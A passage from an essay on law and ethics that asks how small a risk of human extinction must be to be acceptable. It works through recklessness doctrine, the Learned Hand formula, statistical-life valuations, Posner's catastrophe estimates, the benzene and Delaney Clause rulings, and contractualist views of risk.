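Alexander and Ferzan had already accepted a similar conclusion. In their example, Frankie drives carefully to the house of someone she intends to murder. Even careful driving might kill a pedestrian, and since the only purpose of her trip is murder, they conclude that the drive is reckless. They suggest that this seems strange only because driving is familiar. If Frankie walked there with a gun strapped to her back and it misfired, people would readily call her reckless. Simons adds that they would do so even if the gun were no more dangerous than the car.

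They also distinguish being culpable from being liable to punishment. The state may have good reasons to leave some culpable people alone, such as the cost of trials and the difficulty of proof. How culpable someone is also depends on the size of the risk, so Franklin would deserve very little punishment anyway. Their proposed jury instructions make the theory more lenient still, because a person can rely on any good reason he or she knew of, even one that was not a motive. If Franklin knew that the walk would do him good, that counts in his favour. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2022), they describe a later book as reflections on their theory, not an attempt to rethink it.

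Simons doesn't reject the theory outright, but he thinks consent or a small social benefit is enough to justify risks as low as those of careful driving. Deborah, another of the book's characters, drives carefully and gets only the slightest enjoyment from it. Alexander and Ferzan consider this a close case. Simons would allow it because other road users would probably not object, and he would even allow Frankie's drive if she dropped a friend at a shop on the way.

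### A one in a billion chance of killing everyone

Suppose pressing a button has a one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people and does nothing else. Somebody who knows this presses it for no reason, and nothing happens. The expected harm is eight deaths. The second case in the table below adds a moment's amusement for the person pressing the button. In both cases, we set aside the higher threshold for murder and treat the rules as general standards of recklessness.

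| Standard | No benefit | A moment's amusement |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria's probability test | Not reckless | Not reckless |
| *Aubrey* on social utility | Reckless | Probably not reckless |
| England after *R v G* | Reckless | Reckless if the risk was unreasonable |
| *Howard's Criminal Law* | Reckless | Unclear |
| Alexander and Ferzan | Reckless | Reckless |

Victoria's test gives the wrong answer here, at least as a matter of ethics. A one-in-a-billion chance is never "real and not remote", so under the test the person could press the button even for no reason.

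The wording of *Aubrey* creates a strange jump in the threshold for recklessness. If an act is pointless, foreseeing a bare possibility of harm is enough. But a little amusement arguably gives the act slight social utility, and the person must then foresee a real possibility. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people hardly qualifies, so a trivial pleasure would excuse an expected eight deaths. Weighing the harm against the benefit avoids the jump. If the amusement is worth a thousandth of a life, the threshold is 0.001 divided by eight billion, or 1 in 8 trillion, and the button's risk is 8,000 times that. Edelman's version, in which the size of the harm affects whether the risk was reasonable, can reach the same result.

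The objection about Franklin is much weaker here. His stroll seems too trivial to punish because both the probability and the harm are small. If it had a one in a billion chance of killing one person, its expected harm would be a billionth of a death, and the button's would be eight billion times larger. A rule against punishing trivial risks could excuse Franklin but not the person at the button, if it measured triviality by expected harm rather than by probability alone.

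Consent does not easily settle the matter, because people's answers might depend on which risk they are asked about. The button exposes each person to a one in a billion chance of death, and people accept larger risks when they cross a road. Many might accept the button if asked only about their own safety. They might answer differently if asked about a chance that their children and everyone else would die with them. Simons says that a theory of risk should consider how risks are distributed and concentrated, so he need not judge the button by each person's risk separately.

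Alexander and Ferzan's theory rules out pointless risks but can allow grave ones that are useful. If pressing the button also had a one in a thousand chance of saving 9,000 lives, the expected benefit would be nine lives against eight expected deaths. Pressing it would be justified if we counted only people now alive, though counting future generations could reverse the result. Their threshold is therefore zero only when the conduct has no benefit at all, which is rarely true of anything people seriously want to do.

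It also depends on what the person believes, and beliefs about such small chances are unstable. Simons doubts that people who take much larger risks usually have specific beliefs about them. Suppose two people examine the same evidence about the button. One puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and the other rounds it down to zero. If both press it for no reason, Alexander and Ferzan would blame only the first, who estimated the chance more carefully.

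## A runaway barge: the Learned Hand formula and its result for extinction

Unlike criminal law, the civil law of negligence has a formula for calculating a threshold probability. It comes from a court opinion about a sunken barge. If we put a price on everyone's death, the formula gives a threshold for extinction that is very low but not zero.

### The sinking of the *Anna C*

On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside her. A tug, the *Carroll*, came to fetch a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug checked the *Anna C*'s lines and then threw off a rope that joined her group to the barges at the next pier. Soon afterwards her lines gave way. The wind and tide carried all six barges downriver, where a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat,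 but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had left twenty-one hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner, the Conners Marine Company, was partly to blame. He reviewed cases going back to 1843 and found no general rule about absent bargees. He explained that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

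B < PL.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that P is higher in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes. He held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour, unless the bargee had an excuse for his absence. Conners therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. It could recover all the damage from the collision, because a bargee could not have prevented that.

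### From the formula to a threshold

Dividing both sides of the formula by L gives the threshold probability, B/L. Suppose, with invented figures, that a watchman costs $20 a day and the barge and cargo are worth $20,000. The owner needs a watchman if the chance of losing them that day is above 1 in 1,000. If a more valuable cargo makes the loss ten times as large, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. The formula therefore follows the proportional rule.

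Few precautions remove a risk completely, so Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, reads P as how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm. If a watchman reduces the chance of losing the barge from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, P is 2 in 1,000. The burden and the probability must also cover the same period. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. The yearly cost of a warning system should be compared with the average of 2,500 deaths a year, not with the full 250,000.

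Recklessness requires a larger gap between the risk and the burden of avoiding it than negligence does. Under section 2 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which defines recklessness for civil cases, the person must know of the risk or know facts that would make it obvious to others in the same situation. The burden of the precaution must also be so slight relative to the risk that failing to take it demonstrates indifference.

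The section contains no number, but one can represent the idea with a multiple k. If conduct is reckless only when the expected harm is more than k times the burden, the threshold is

p = kB / L.

With k set at 10, the owner of the first barge is reckless if the chance of losing it is above 1 in 100. This threshold is ten times higher than the one for negligence, but it still falls in proportion as the loss grows. It would stop falling only if k grew along with L, meaning that courts required the expected loss to exceed the burden of precaution by a larger multiple for a larger disaster, and nothing in the section suggests that they should.

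### A price on everyone's death

To apply the formula to extinction, we must put L and B in the same units. American government agencies put money values on deaths when they assess safety rules. They study how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, and how much extra pay they will accept to slightly increase it. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

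The United States Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. Allowing for some inflation since then, a round number is $13 million. At that value, the extinction of the 8.2 billion people alive would be a loss of about $107 quadrillion, or roughly 10¹⁷ dollars.

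Suppose that an experiment would bring benefits worth $1 billion, and that the only way to remove its risk of extinction is not to run it. The burden is then the $1 billion in lost benefits. Dividing it by the loss from extinction gives a threshold of 1 in 107 million, above which running the experiment is negligent. The table shows the threshold for other values of a life, and for recklessness, which is set at ten times the threshold for negligence. The lowest value of a life is an illustrative average for a world in which most people are much poorer than Americans. The $6.1 million is an older figure from the Environmental Protection Agency, which Sunstein, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, traces mostly to studies of actual risks. The last row multiplies the loss by a thousand, an arbitrary number, to count people who would otherwise have lived in the future.

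| Value of one life | Loss from extinction | Negligent above | Reckless above (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $8.2 quadrillion | 1 in 8.2 million | 1 in 820,000 |
| $6.1 million | $50 quadrillion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5 million |
| $13 million | $107 quadrillion | 1 in 107 million | 1 in 10.7 million |
| $13 million, times 1,000 for future people | $107 quintillion | 1 in 107 billion | 1 in 10.7 billion |

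The threshold in this table varies by a factor of about thirteen depending on the price put on a life. It can vary much more depending on how future people are counted, since the formula doesn't limit how much they can multiply the harm.

The acceptable probability of extinction depends just as much on the benefit. If each life is valued at $13 million, an experiment worth $1,000 becomes negligent when its risk of extinction exceeds about 1 in 107 trillion, while a project worth $1 trillion could carry a risk of up to 1 in 107,000, or some 77,000 expected deaths. The formula therefore sets no single acceptable probability, and it permits surprisingly large risks when a project is valuable enough.

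### Posner's discount for small probabilities

Richard Posner, a law professor who became a federal appeals judge, made the formula famous from the 1970s onwards by arguing that courts had long followed it without saying so. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he applied similar arithmetic to asteroids, a collider accident, climate change and bioterrorism. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a critical review of the book, Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion by counting six billion deaths, doubling them to allow for future lives, and pricing each at only $50,000.

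Posner endorsed the usual value of a few million dollars per life for ordinary risks, but divided it by about a hundred when the probability of death was below one in a million. One of his reasons was that people tend to ignore such small chances. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive and points out that people often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar or dreaded.

The discount makes the expected loss from extinction jump at a probability of one in a million. The loss is $600 million just below that probability and $24 billion just above it, where each life is valued at the $2 million Posner used for likelier disasters. A project worth any amount between those two figures passes just below one in a million and fails just above it, so its threshold is, oddly, the same whether it is worth $1 billion or $20 billion.

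Posner's figures also put the cost of extinction below that of some smaller disasters. He valued the loss from an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everyone, because the smaller strike was likely enough that he didn't discount the value of each life. In a talk about the book, reported by Reason magazine, he put the cost of a plague killing 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. A disaster can't cost less because it kills more people, so the discount is best left out.

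Posner also ran the calculation backwards, dividing annual spending on a disaster by the loss it would cause to find the probability at which the spending equals the expected loss. For asteroids, spending of about $4 million a year divided by a loss of $3 quadrillion gives roughly 1 in 750 million, but scientists put the annual chance of such a strike at about 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that governments should spend more, and Parson agrees about asteroids.

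Parson objects to the method, however, because it ignores how well the spending works. Suppose that each 1 per cent increase in spending E reduces the probability P by ε per cent. The total of spending and expected loss, E + PL, is then lowest when

E / L = εP.

Posner's quotient equals the probability only if ε is 1. If ε is 0.1, the right amount to spend is a tenth of the expected loss, and if no precaution works, the right amount is zero. The experiment worth $1 billion avoids this problem, because cancelling it would certainly remove the risk it creates.

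Posner's calculation for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York shows how much the result depends on the assumed probability and value of life. Some people had feared that the collisions might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. Posner put the collider's net benefit at $400 million and the chance of this disaster at 1 in 10 million a year for ten years. He valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, so the risk cost about $500 million in present value, $100 million more than the benefit. Parson recalculated with 1 in 500 million, the upper limit estimated by a team at the European laboratory CERN. That reduced the cost of the risk to $10 million and made the collider worth building. But restoring the ordinary value of life would multiply either cost by 40 to 100, and at Posner's probability the risk would then cost at least $20 billion.

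### The case from present lives alone

Counting future people can make almost any present sacrifice worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could not sustain a policy based on this reasoning, because most voters have only limited concern for whether future generations exist. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future people are given no weight.

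Their example is a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and estimate that the programme would reduce the chance of one that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, it would save 181,500 lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even if the whole benefit arrives after ten years and is discounted at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans who are already alive.

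Shulman and Thornley chose cautious prices and discount rates, so the argument depends mostly on their estimate that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This is an informed guess, which they defend by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. At their prices, the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points, so the result would hold if the true reduction were a third smaller than their guess, but not if it were a tenth of it.

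### Whether a price for small risks fits extinction

A value taken from small personal risks may seem unsuitable for pricing everyone's death. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an economics paper, warns that the value of a statistical life is a local measure, meaning that it applies to small changes in risk, and that people would pay much more to avoid a certain or likely death. The Harvard Crimson reports Posner's example of Russian roulette, in which most people would want perhaps many billions of dollars to accept a one in six chance of dying. At $13 million a life, that chance would be valued at only about $2.2 million.

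This objection is weaker when the probability of extinction is small. At $13 million a life, each person would pay about 12 cents to remove a 1 in 107 million chance of death. Across 8.2 billion people, those payments add up to the $1 billion that the experiment is worth. This calculation doesn't require anyone to put a price on certain death, and Parson notes that standard economic models give a constant value of life for risks below about 1 in 1,000. The objection would be decisive if the chance of extinction were one in six.

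The 12 cents is still probably too low for people with an American's income, and a higher value would lower the threshold. The figure comes from choices about dying while one's family and country carry on, and people might pay more to remove the same personal risk if everyone they knew would die with them. The manner of death can matter too. Shulman and Thornley note that American and British officials have recommended higher values for deaths from cancer than for fatal accidents, and they suggest that deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics should also be given higher values.

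It may also be a mistake to price each disaster separately. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, a society that removes one catastrophic risk becomes somewhat less willing to pay to remove others. Asteroid defence, for example, is worth less in a world that no longer faces a climate catastrophe. The loss used in the Hand formula for one experiment therefore depends on what else threatens humanity.

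### When the expected loss has no limit

All these calculations require the expected loss to be finite. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, a working paper on climate change, questioned whether it always is. People have limited data about extreme outcomes, so they can't be sure that the probability falls quickly enough, as the damage grows, to keep the expected loss finite.

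Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of 100 has a probability of 1 in 100, and so on. Each adds 1 to the expected loss. If there is no largest loss, the sum never stops growing. Risk aversion makes this worse, because losing another dollar hurts more as people become poorer. In the usual models, that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) explains that, under these assumptions, society should give up almost all its income to avoid even a slight possibility of catastrophe. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

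An infinite L would make the threshold B/L zero, so taking any chance of catastrophe would be negligent, however valuable the project. But refusing a project can also leave people exposed to catastrophe. As Phillips-Robins points out, research on new pathogens might cause the next pandemic or help to stop it. If the expected loss is infinite on both sides, the formula gives no answer.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem implies absurd spending. Bailey reports in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* that Nordhaus calculated the world would have to pay $10 trillion to avoid a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. At $13 million a life, removing that chance of extinction is worth about $1 million. To justify $10 trillion, the loss would have to be 10²⁴ dollars, about ten million times the figure in the table.

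That comparison is a good reason to doubt Weitzman's assumptions. Nordhaus's other point, that people don't spend such sums, is weaker because Posner's complaint was that they spend too little. Phillips-Robins instead rejects an infinite loss because extinction limits how much people can lose.

The limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to choose its value. Suppose the probability falls only fivefold for each tenfold increase in the loss. Each tenfold step then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the largest loss accounts for about half the total. Because raising the limit changes the answer a great deal, Phillips-Robins would have officials calculate the costs and benefits but also give a plausible argument in words for their decision.

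### What courts do with the formula

Hand's formula is much better known to law students than to juries. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned such a test, all between 1938 and 1949. He never used it in those opinions to decide whether someone had been negligent, and he essentially abandoned it in the last one. By July 2002 the federal appeals courts had cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times, 25 of them in Posner's court. Standard jury instructions omit the test, with one very limited exception.

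Wright argues that courts instead apply standards of justice, which take account of who benefits and who is in danger. Most people think it wrong to expose others, for one's own gain, to a substantial risk they have not accepted, even if the gain is larger than the expected loss. On that view, a company's profits could not justify endangering everyone. But the risk must still be "substantial", so Wright's standard leaves the same doubt about very small probabilities as the Model Penal Code.

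His evidence shows that B/L poorly describes how courts decide cases. It has less bearing on whether the ratio is a sensible guide for a laboratory or a government, which can do the calculation in advance. The sliding scale doesn't depend on the formula, since a jury can demand more care against worse harms without multiplying anything.

Weil accepts economic efficiency as the aim but argues that the formula fails to achieve it. If a precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent, the injurer may omit it and pay nothing, and the victims bear the loss. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian owes no damages, so people have too little reason to drive less. A court could in principle ask whether the trip was worth taking, but courts don't, because they have no good way to value a stranger's car trip or pet dog. They would be more likely to ask whether the billion-dollar experiment needed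 another safety test than whether anyone should run it.

For accidents, one remedy is strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Weil, who has also proposed liability rules for AI, would adjust this to allow for risks that the victims helped to create. Neither rule works after extinction, when nobody is left to pay or to receive the money. Weil also considers a charge that rises with the danger of the activity, but thinks it impractical for most accidents. For extinction, such a charge could at least be collected beforehand. If each life is valued at $13 million, the charge for a 1 in a billion chance of extinction would be about $107 million, but the parties would first have to agree on that probability.

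*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a law review article, objects to starting by adding up everyone's burdens and losses. It proposes first comparing the person who would bear the heaviest burden with the person who faces the largest expected loss. One of its examples is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel system could explode. Ford argued that an $11 safety feature would cost $137 million across all its cars and prevent only $49.5 million in harm, but the jury found the company negligent. According to the article, comparing individuals would have favoured fitting the part. But at Ford's valuations, the average expected loss was only about $4 a car, so the argument works only if some people were much more exposed than average or if deaths are given a higher monetary value.

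A small risk of extinction falls equally on everyone. At 1 in 107 million, each person's expected loss is about 12 cents, while a researcher might lose a $100,000 salary if the experiment doesn't go ahead. The comparison between individuals therefore favours the experiment, whether the risk falls on eight people or eight billion. The article's approach would also compare totals, but only when the individual stakes are roughly equal. Comparing the salary with a death, without discounting for probability, could avoid this result, but it would make almost any activity that might kill somebody negligent.

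### Small risks in English law

English judges consider the same factors as Hand, usually without arithmetic. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground and injured a woman in the road. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent. Lord Reid, as Weil recounts, considered both the chance of hitting someone and how serious any injury was likely to be, but he refused to consider how difficult it would be to prevent one. He thought that if the club couldn't play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't play there at all.

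On that approach, P and L matter but B does not. A billion-dollar benefit would not excuse an experiment that created a substantial risk, and if the risk was small enough, nobody would need to show any benefit.

*Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951) is a clearer example of the sliding scale. The council knew that one of its garage workers could see with only one eye, but it gave him no goggles. A chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him. He was no more likely to have an accident than his workmates, but a majority of the House of Lords held that the council had to take account of the graver injury he would suffer. So a precaution could be necessary for him even if the council could reasonably omit it for a man with two good eyes.

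Lord Reid returned to small risks in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a 1966 decision of the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia. Engineers on a ship had let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil caught fire, apparently because of welding at a wharf, and damaged two other ships. Experts had thought such oil very hard to ignite on water, so the chance of a fire was small. But Reid said that a reasonable person would neglect a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because the spill was illegal and wasted the ship's own oil.

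Hand's formula gives the same answer when B, the burden of precautions, is zero or negative. Reid also reinterpreted *Bolton* as a case in which a reasonable person could think it right to neglect the risk, which brought that burden back into the comparison.

He still distinguished a real risk from one that a reasonable person would brush aside as far-fetched. If "far-fetched" means merely improbable, a laboratory might ignore a 1 in 107 million chance of extinction, despite its expected toll of 77 deaths. If the term covers only what Howard's textbook calls a bare logical possibility, the laboratory would have to weigh that chance.

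## The benzene ruling: risks the law treats as too small to regulate

English judges never said how improbable a danger must be before a reasonable person may ignore it, but American regulators have set numerical thresholds. The best known is a one in a million chance of death over a lifetime. Regulators use that figure for hazards that kill people one at a time, such as traces of a chemical in food, though a laboratory planning an experiment with a 1 in 107 million chance of killing everyone might hope to rely on it too.

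### Benzene and "significant risk"

Benzene is an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, and workers who breathe a lot of it can develop leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, cut the permitted level in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA had no direct evidence that ten parts per million caused leukaemia, but its policy was to presume that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe, and to set the lowest limit that the industry could meet and still stay in business.

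In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority agreed that a "safe" workplace need not be "risk-free", so OSHA first had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" of harm. Justice John Paul Stevens added that this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well think the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene has a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, so these examples are not a holding of the Court.

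Stevens's two risks are also closer than they look, because his figure for water is for a single drink, while his figure for petrol vapour is for regular exposure. Somebody who has eight drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 204,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 4,900, or about a fifth of the risk from the petrol vapour.

OSHA lost because it had not made the required finding. The justices did not decide that the risk was too small to regulate. An industry witness had calculated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of up to 1 in 2,000 for each worker, which OSHA might reasonably have called significant. But OSHA rejected the estimate as too low and said that nobody could measure the benefit of the new limit precisely.

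Stevens and the two justices who joined him also wanted OSHA to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, though it could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. That burden is hard to meet for dangers nobody has observed. Suppose a theory has a 1 in 10 chance of being correct, and that if it is, an experiment has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. The overall chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as in the petrol example. An agency that had to prove the danger was more likely real than not would still lose, because the theory is probably wrong.

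### No exception for trivial cancer risks

Congress set a much stricter rule for additives. The Delaney Clause forbids the approval of any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the danger to consumers. Congress adopted it for food additives in 1958 and for colourings in 1960.

In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to soften the rule by approving two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The FDA relied on the de minimis doctrine, an old principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles, and said it would generally treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as trivial.

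The D.C. Circuit, in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), agreed that the risks were trivial. The judges noted that a person runs a one in a million lifetime risk by eating one peanut every 250 days with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural poison, or by spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver instead of Washington, where cosmic radiation is weaker. But "with some reluctance" they refused to read an exception into the clause. Congress had told the FDA to weigh several factors for other dangers from dyes, but for cancer the only question was whether the dye caused it. A House committee had also considered and rejected a proposal to let scientists tolerate tiny amounts. The ruling covered only colourings, and the judges left open whether the clause for food additives was equally strict.

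The Delaney Clause shows that a legislature can set a threshold of zero without treating the harm as infinite. The judges suggested that Congress might have wanted a zero threshold for colourings because people greatly feared cancer and colourings seemed to have little value. Congressman Delaney thought they had none except "eye appeal". This reasoning resembles the view in *Aubrey* that a bare possibility of harm is enough when an act is worthless, and it is much harder to defend for something people need.

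A zero threshold can increase the danger. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a 1 in 20 million cancer risk could switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other kind of poisoning. A ban on every experiment that might cause extinction could backfire in the same way.

### How one in a million spread

The FDA lost the case about the dyes, but its figure of one in a million was already in use for other substances, and in 1990 Congress wrote it into the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must consider stricter limits on emissions if the person most exposed to a pollutant has a cancer risk above that level. In 1996 Congress replaced the ban on certain cancer-causing pesticides in processed food with a requirement of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. Turner (2011) describes the new standard as allowing no more than a one in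 a million risk of cancer, and notes that Congress left the Delaney Clause for food additives in place. *Against "Individual Risk"* (Adler 2005), a survey and critique of how American agencies measure danger, traces that number to the House committee's report.

Other agencies tolerated higher risks. When Adler wrote, OSHA generally treated a risk of more than 1 in 1,000 to any worker as significant, the figure in Stevens's petrol example. The EPA classed a cancer-causing substance as hazardous waste if dumping it would expose the people nearby to a risk above 1 in 10,000. Its target for cleaning up old toxic dumps was a risk between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million. These differences make it hard to regard one in a million as a natural boundary between real and imaginary dangers.

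Regulators also deliberately overestimate the risks they compare with these thresholds. In defending the approval of the dyes, the U.S. Department of Justice explained that the risk figures were theoretical and rested on assumptions meant to greatly overstate the danger. It argued that in all likelihood nobody would ever get cancer from either dye. For the red dye, that is true only if the estimate was too high, because if all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had used it and faced a risk of 1 in 9 million, about 27 would have developed cancer. A physicist's best estimate of one in a million therefore indicates a greater risk than a toxicologist's upper limit of one in a million.

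### One in a million for each of 8.2 billion people

All these thresholds limit individual risk, the probability that an activity kills a given person, usually someone heavily exposed. They do not limit the number of people exposed. Adler illustrates this omission with a hypothetical waste dump, workplace chemical and drinking water chemical, each of which gives everyone exposed a one in a million chance of death. The table adds a pollutant and an experiment, the two worldwide hazards compared in the discussion of *People v. Hall*.

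| Hazard | People exposed | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste dump | 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1 in 100 |
| Workplace chemical | 1 million | 1 | about 63 in 100 |
| Chemical in drinking water | 100 million | 100 | almost certain |
| Worldwide pollutant | 8.2 billion | 8,200 | almost certain |
| Experiment that might cause extinction | 8.2 billion | 8,200 | 1 in a million |

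All five risks just meet a limit of one in a million. The limit is sensible for the dump, which will probably never kill anyone. But it allows 8,200 expected deaths from each of the last two, a loss of about $107 billion at $13 million a life. Under the Hand formula, taking either risk would be negligent unless avoiding it cost at least that much.

If each person's risk from the pollutant is independent of everyone else's, the pollutant will almost certainly kill between 7,900 and 8,500 people, whereas the experiment will kill nobody or everybody. The two hazards are identical under a limit on individual risk, but regulators of dams and some other dangerous installations set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

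Anyone who gives weight to future generations must count the experiment as much worse than the pollutant. The comparison with peanuts and Denver is also misleading. A person who ate 2,000 kinds of food, each with a one in a million risk of death, would have about a 1 in 500 chance of dying from them. Running 2,000 experiments, each with a one in a million chance of causing extinction, would carry the same chance of killing everyone.

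### Whether each person could reasonably object

Some moral philosophers think it right to look at individuals. Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They consider each person's objection separately, so many small objections do not add up to a large one. *Contractualism and Social Risk* (Frick 2015) develops a version for risky choices, called ex ante ("beforehand") contractualism. Under this version, we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, and the strength of a person's claim depends on what they can expect to gain or lose, judged before anyone knows the outcome.

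A vaccine shows why this view is attractive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vaccine has a 1 in a million chance of killing a child but removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease. Vaccinating ten million children will probably kill about ten of them. But each child's prospects are better with the vaccine, so no child could reasonably object beforehand. This makes the programme as easy to justify for ten million children as for ten.

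Let b be the value of what one person gains from an activity and h the value of that person's life. On this view, the activity is acceptable to that person up to a probability of

p = b / h.

The acceptable probability does not depend on the number of people, N. If h is $13 million, a gain worth $13 to each person justifies a one in a million chance of death. The Hand formula gives the same answer if everyone shares the benefit equally, because the total benefit is then Nb, the total loss is Nh, and N cancels out. If we ignore future people, the two methods therefore disagree only when some people gain or lose more than others.

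As with the researcher's salary in the previous section, somebody who stands to gain a lot from an experiment usually seems to have a stronger claim than any one person exposed to its tiny risk of causing extinction. A contractualist could reasonably reply, much as Wright does, that private gain doesn't give anyone a claim to endanger others.

That reply doesn't help when both options would save lives. Suppose a government can pay for one of two safety programmes. The first removes a 1 in 1,000 risk of fatal leukaemia from 5,000 benzene workers, which saves five lives on average. The second removes a one in a million risk of extinction, which saves 8,200 on average. Each worker's claim to the first programme is about a thousand times as strong as anyone's claim to the second, so ex ante contractualism favours the workers. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014)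 discusses the general conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that the theory fits many people's intuitions about such cases but might not fit all of them, and treats it as at most one part of an ethics of risk.

A contractualist can also count extinction as worse for each person than an ordinary death. If it is ten times as bad for each person, the threshold falls by a factor of ten, not 8.2 billion. The loss of future generations is harder to include. People who never exist have no claims, so their absence counts only to the extent that people now alive care about it.

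Another option is to judge the complaints people would have afterwards. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should switch to this ex post approach, because judging beforehand has consequences they would find very hard to accept. The switch makes a large difference for the worldwide pollutant, because somebody will almost certainly die, and that person's complaint is about losing their life, not about a small risk. But it may give a worse result for the experiment. If we discount the complaint by the chance that anyone will ever have it, the experiment becomes about a million times less objectionable than the pollutant, although both have the same expected number of deaths.

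### Adler's case against cut-offs

Population size was only one of Adler's complaints. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, argues that no cut-off for small probabilities has a basis in ideal moral theory, meaning a theory for people who reason perfectly and always try to do right. For anyone who judges policies by their results, the expected value of a policy A is

P × V(A, harm) + (1 − P) × V(A, no harm),

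where P is the probability of the harm and each V is the average value of the results in that case. As P falls, the harm gradually loses weight. Nothing special happens at one in a million.

Adler rejects cut-offs even in a theory of rights, where they might seem to fit better because a person can hardly complain about every minute risk. If somebody plays Russian roulette with you for thrills, using a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding, and it kills you, they have surely wronged you. He thinks a theory of rights should require the benefits to exceed the value of the lives expected to be lost by some multiple m. His example is a polluting process that saves $70 million a year but causes ten extra deaths, valued at $60 million. The benefit is only 7/6 of that value, so the process violates people's rights. If the risks were a hundred times smaller and the savings unchanged, it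 might be acceptable. If the savings were also a hundred times smaller, it would be wrong again, even though nobody's risk would exceed one in a million.

Applied to extinction, this gives a threshold of

p = B / (mL),

where B is the benefit and L the loss from extinction. With m set at 10, an experiment worth $1 billion is acceptable only if its risk is below about 1 in 1.07 billion, ten times stricter than the Hand formula. Adler leaves open what contractualists of Scanlon's kind should say about cut-offs. Most of them would probably not want to give up limits on individual risk altogether, and they have a point. If a factory gave each of its 20 neighbours a 1 in 10 chance of death, the expected loss would be only $26 million, and a comparison of totals could easily allow it. A separate limit protects those neighbours. Everyone faces the same risk from extinction, so there is no such group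 to protect, and a limit of one in a million does very little.

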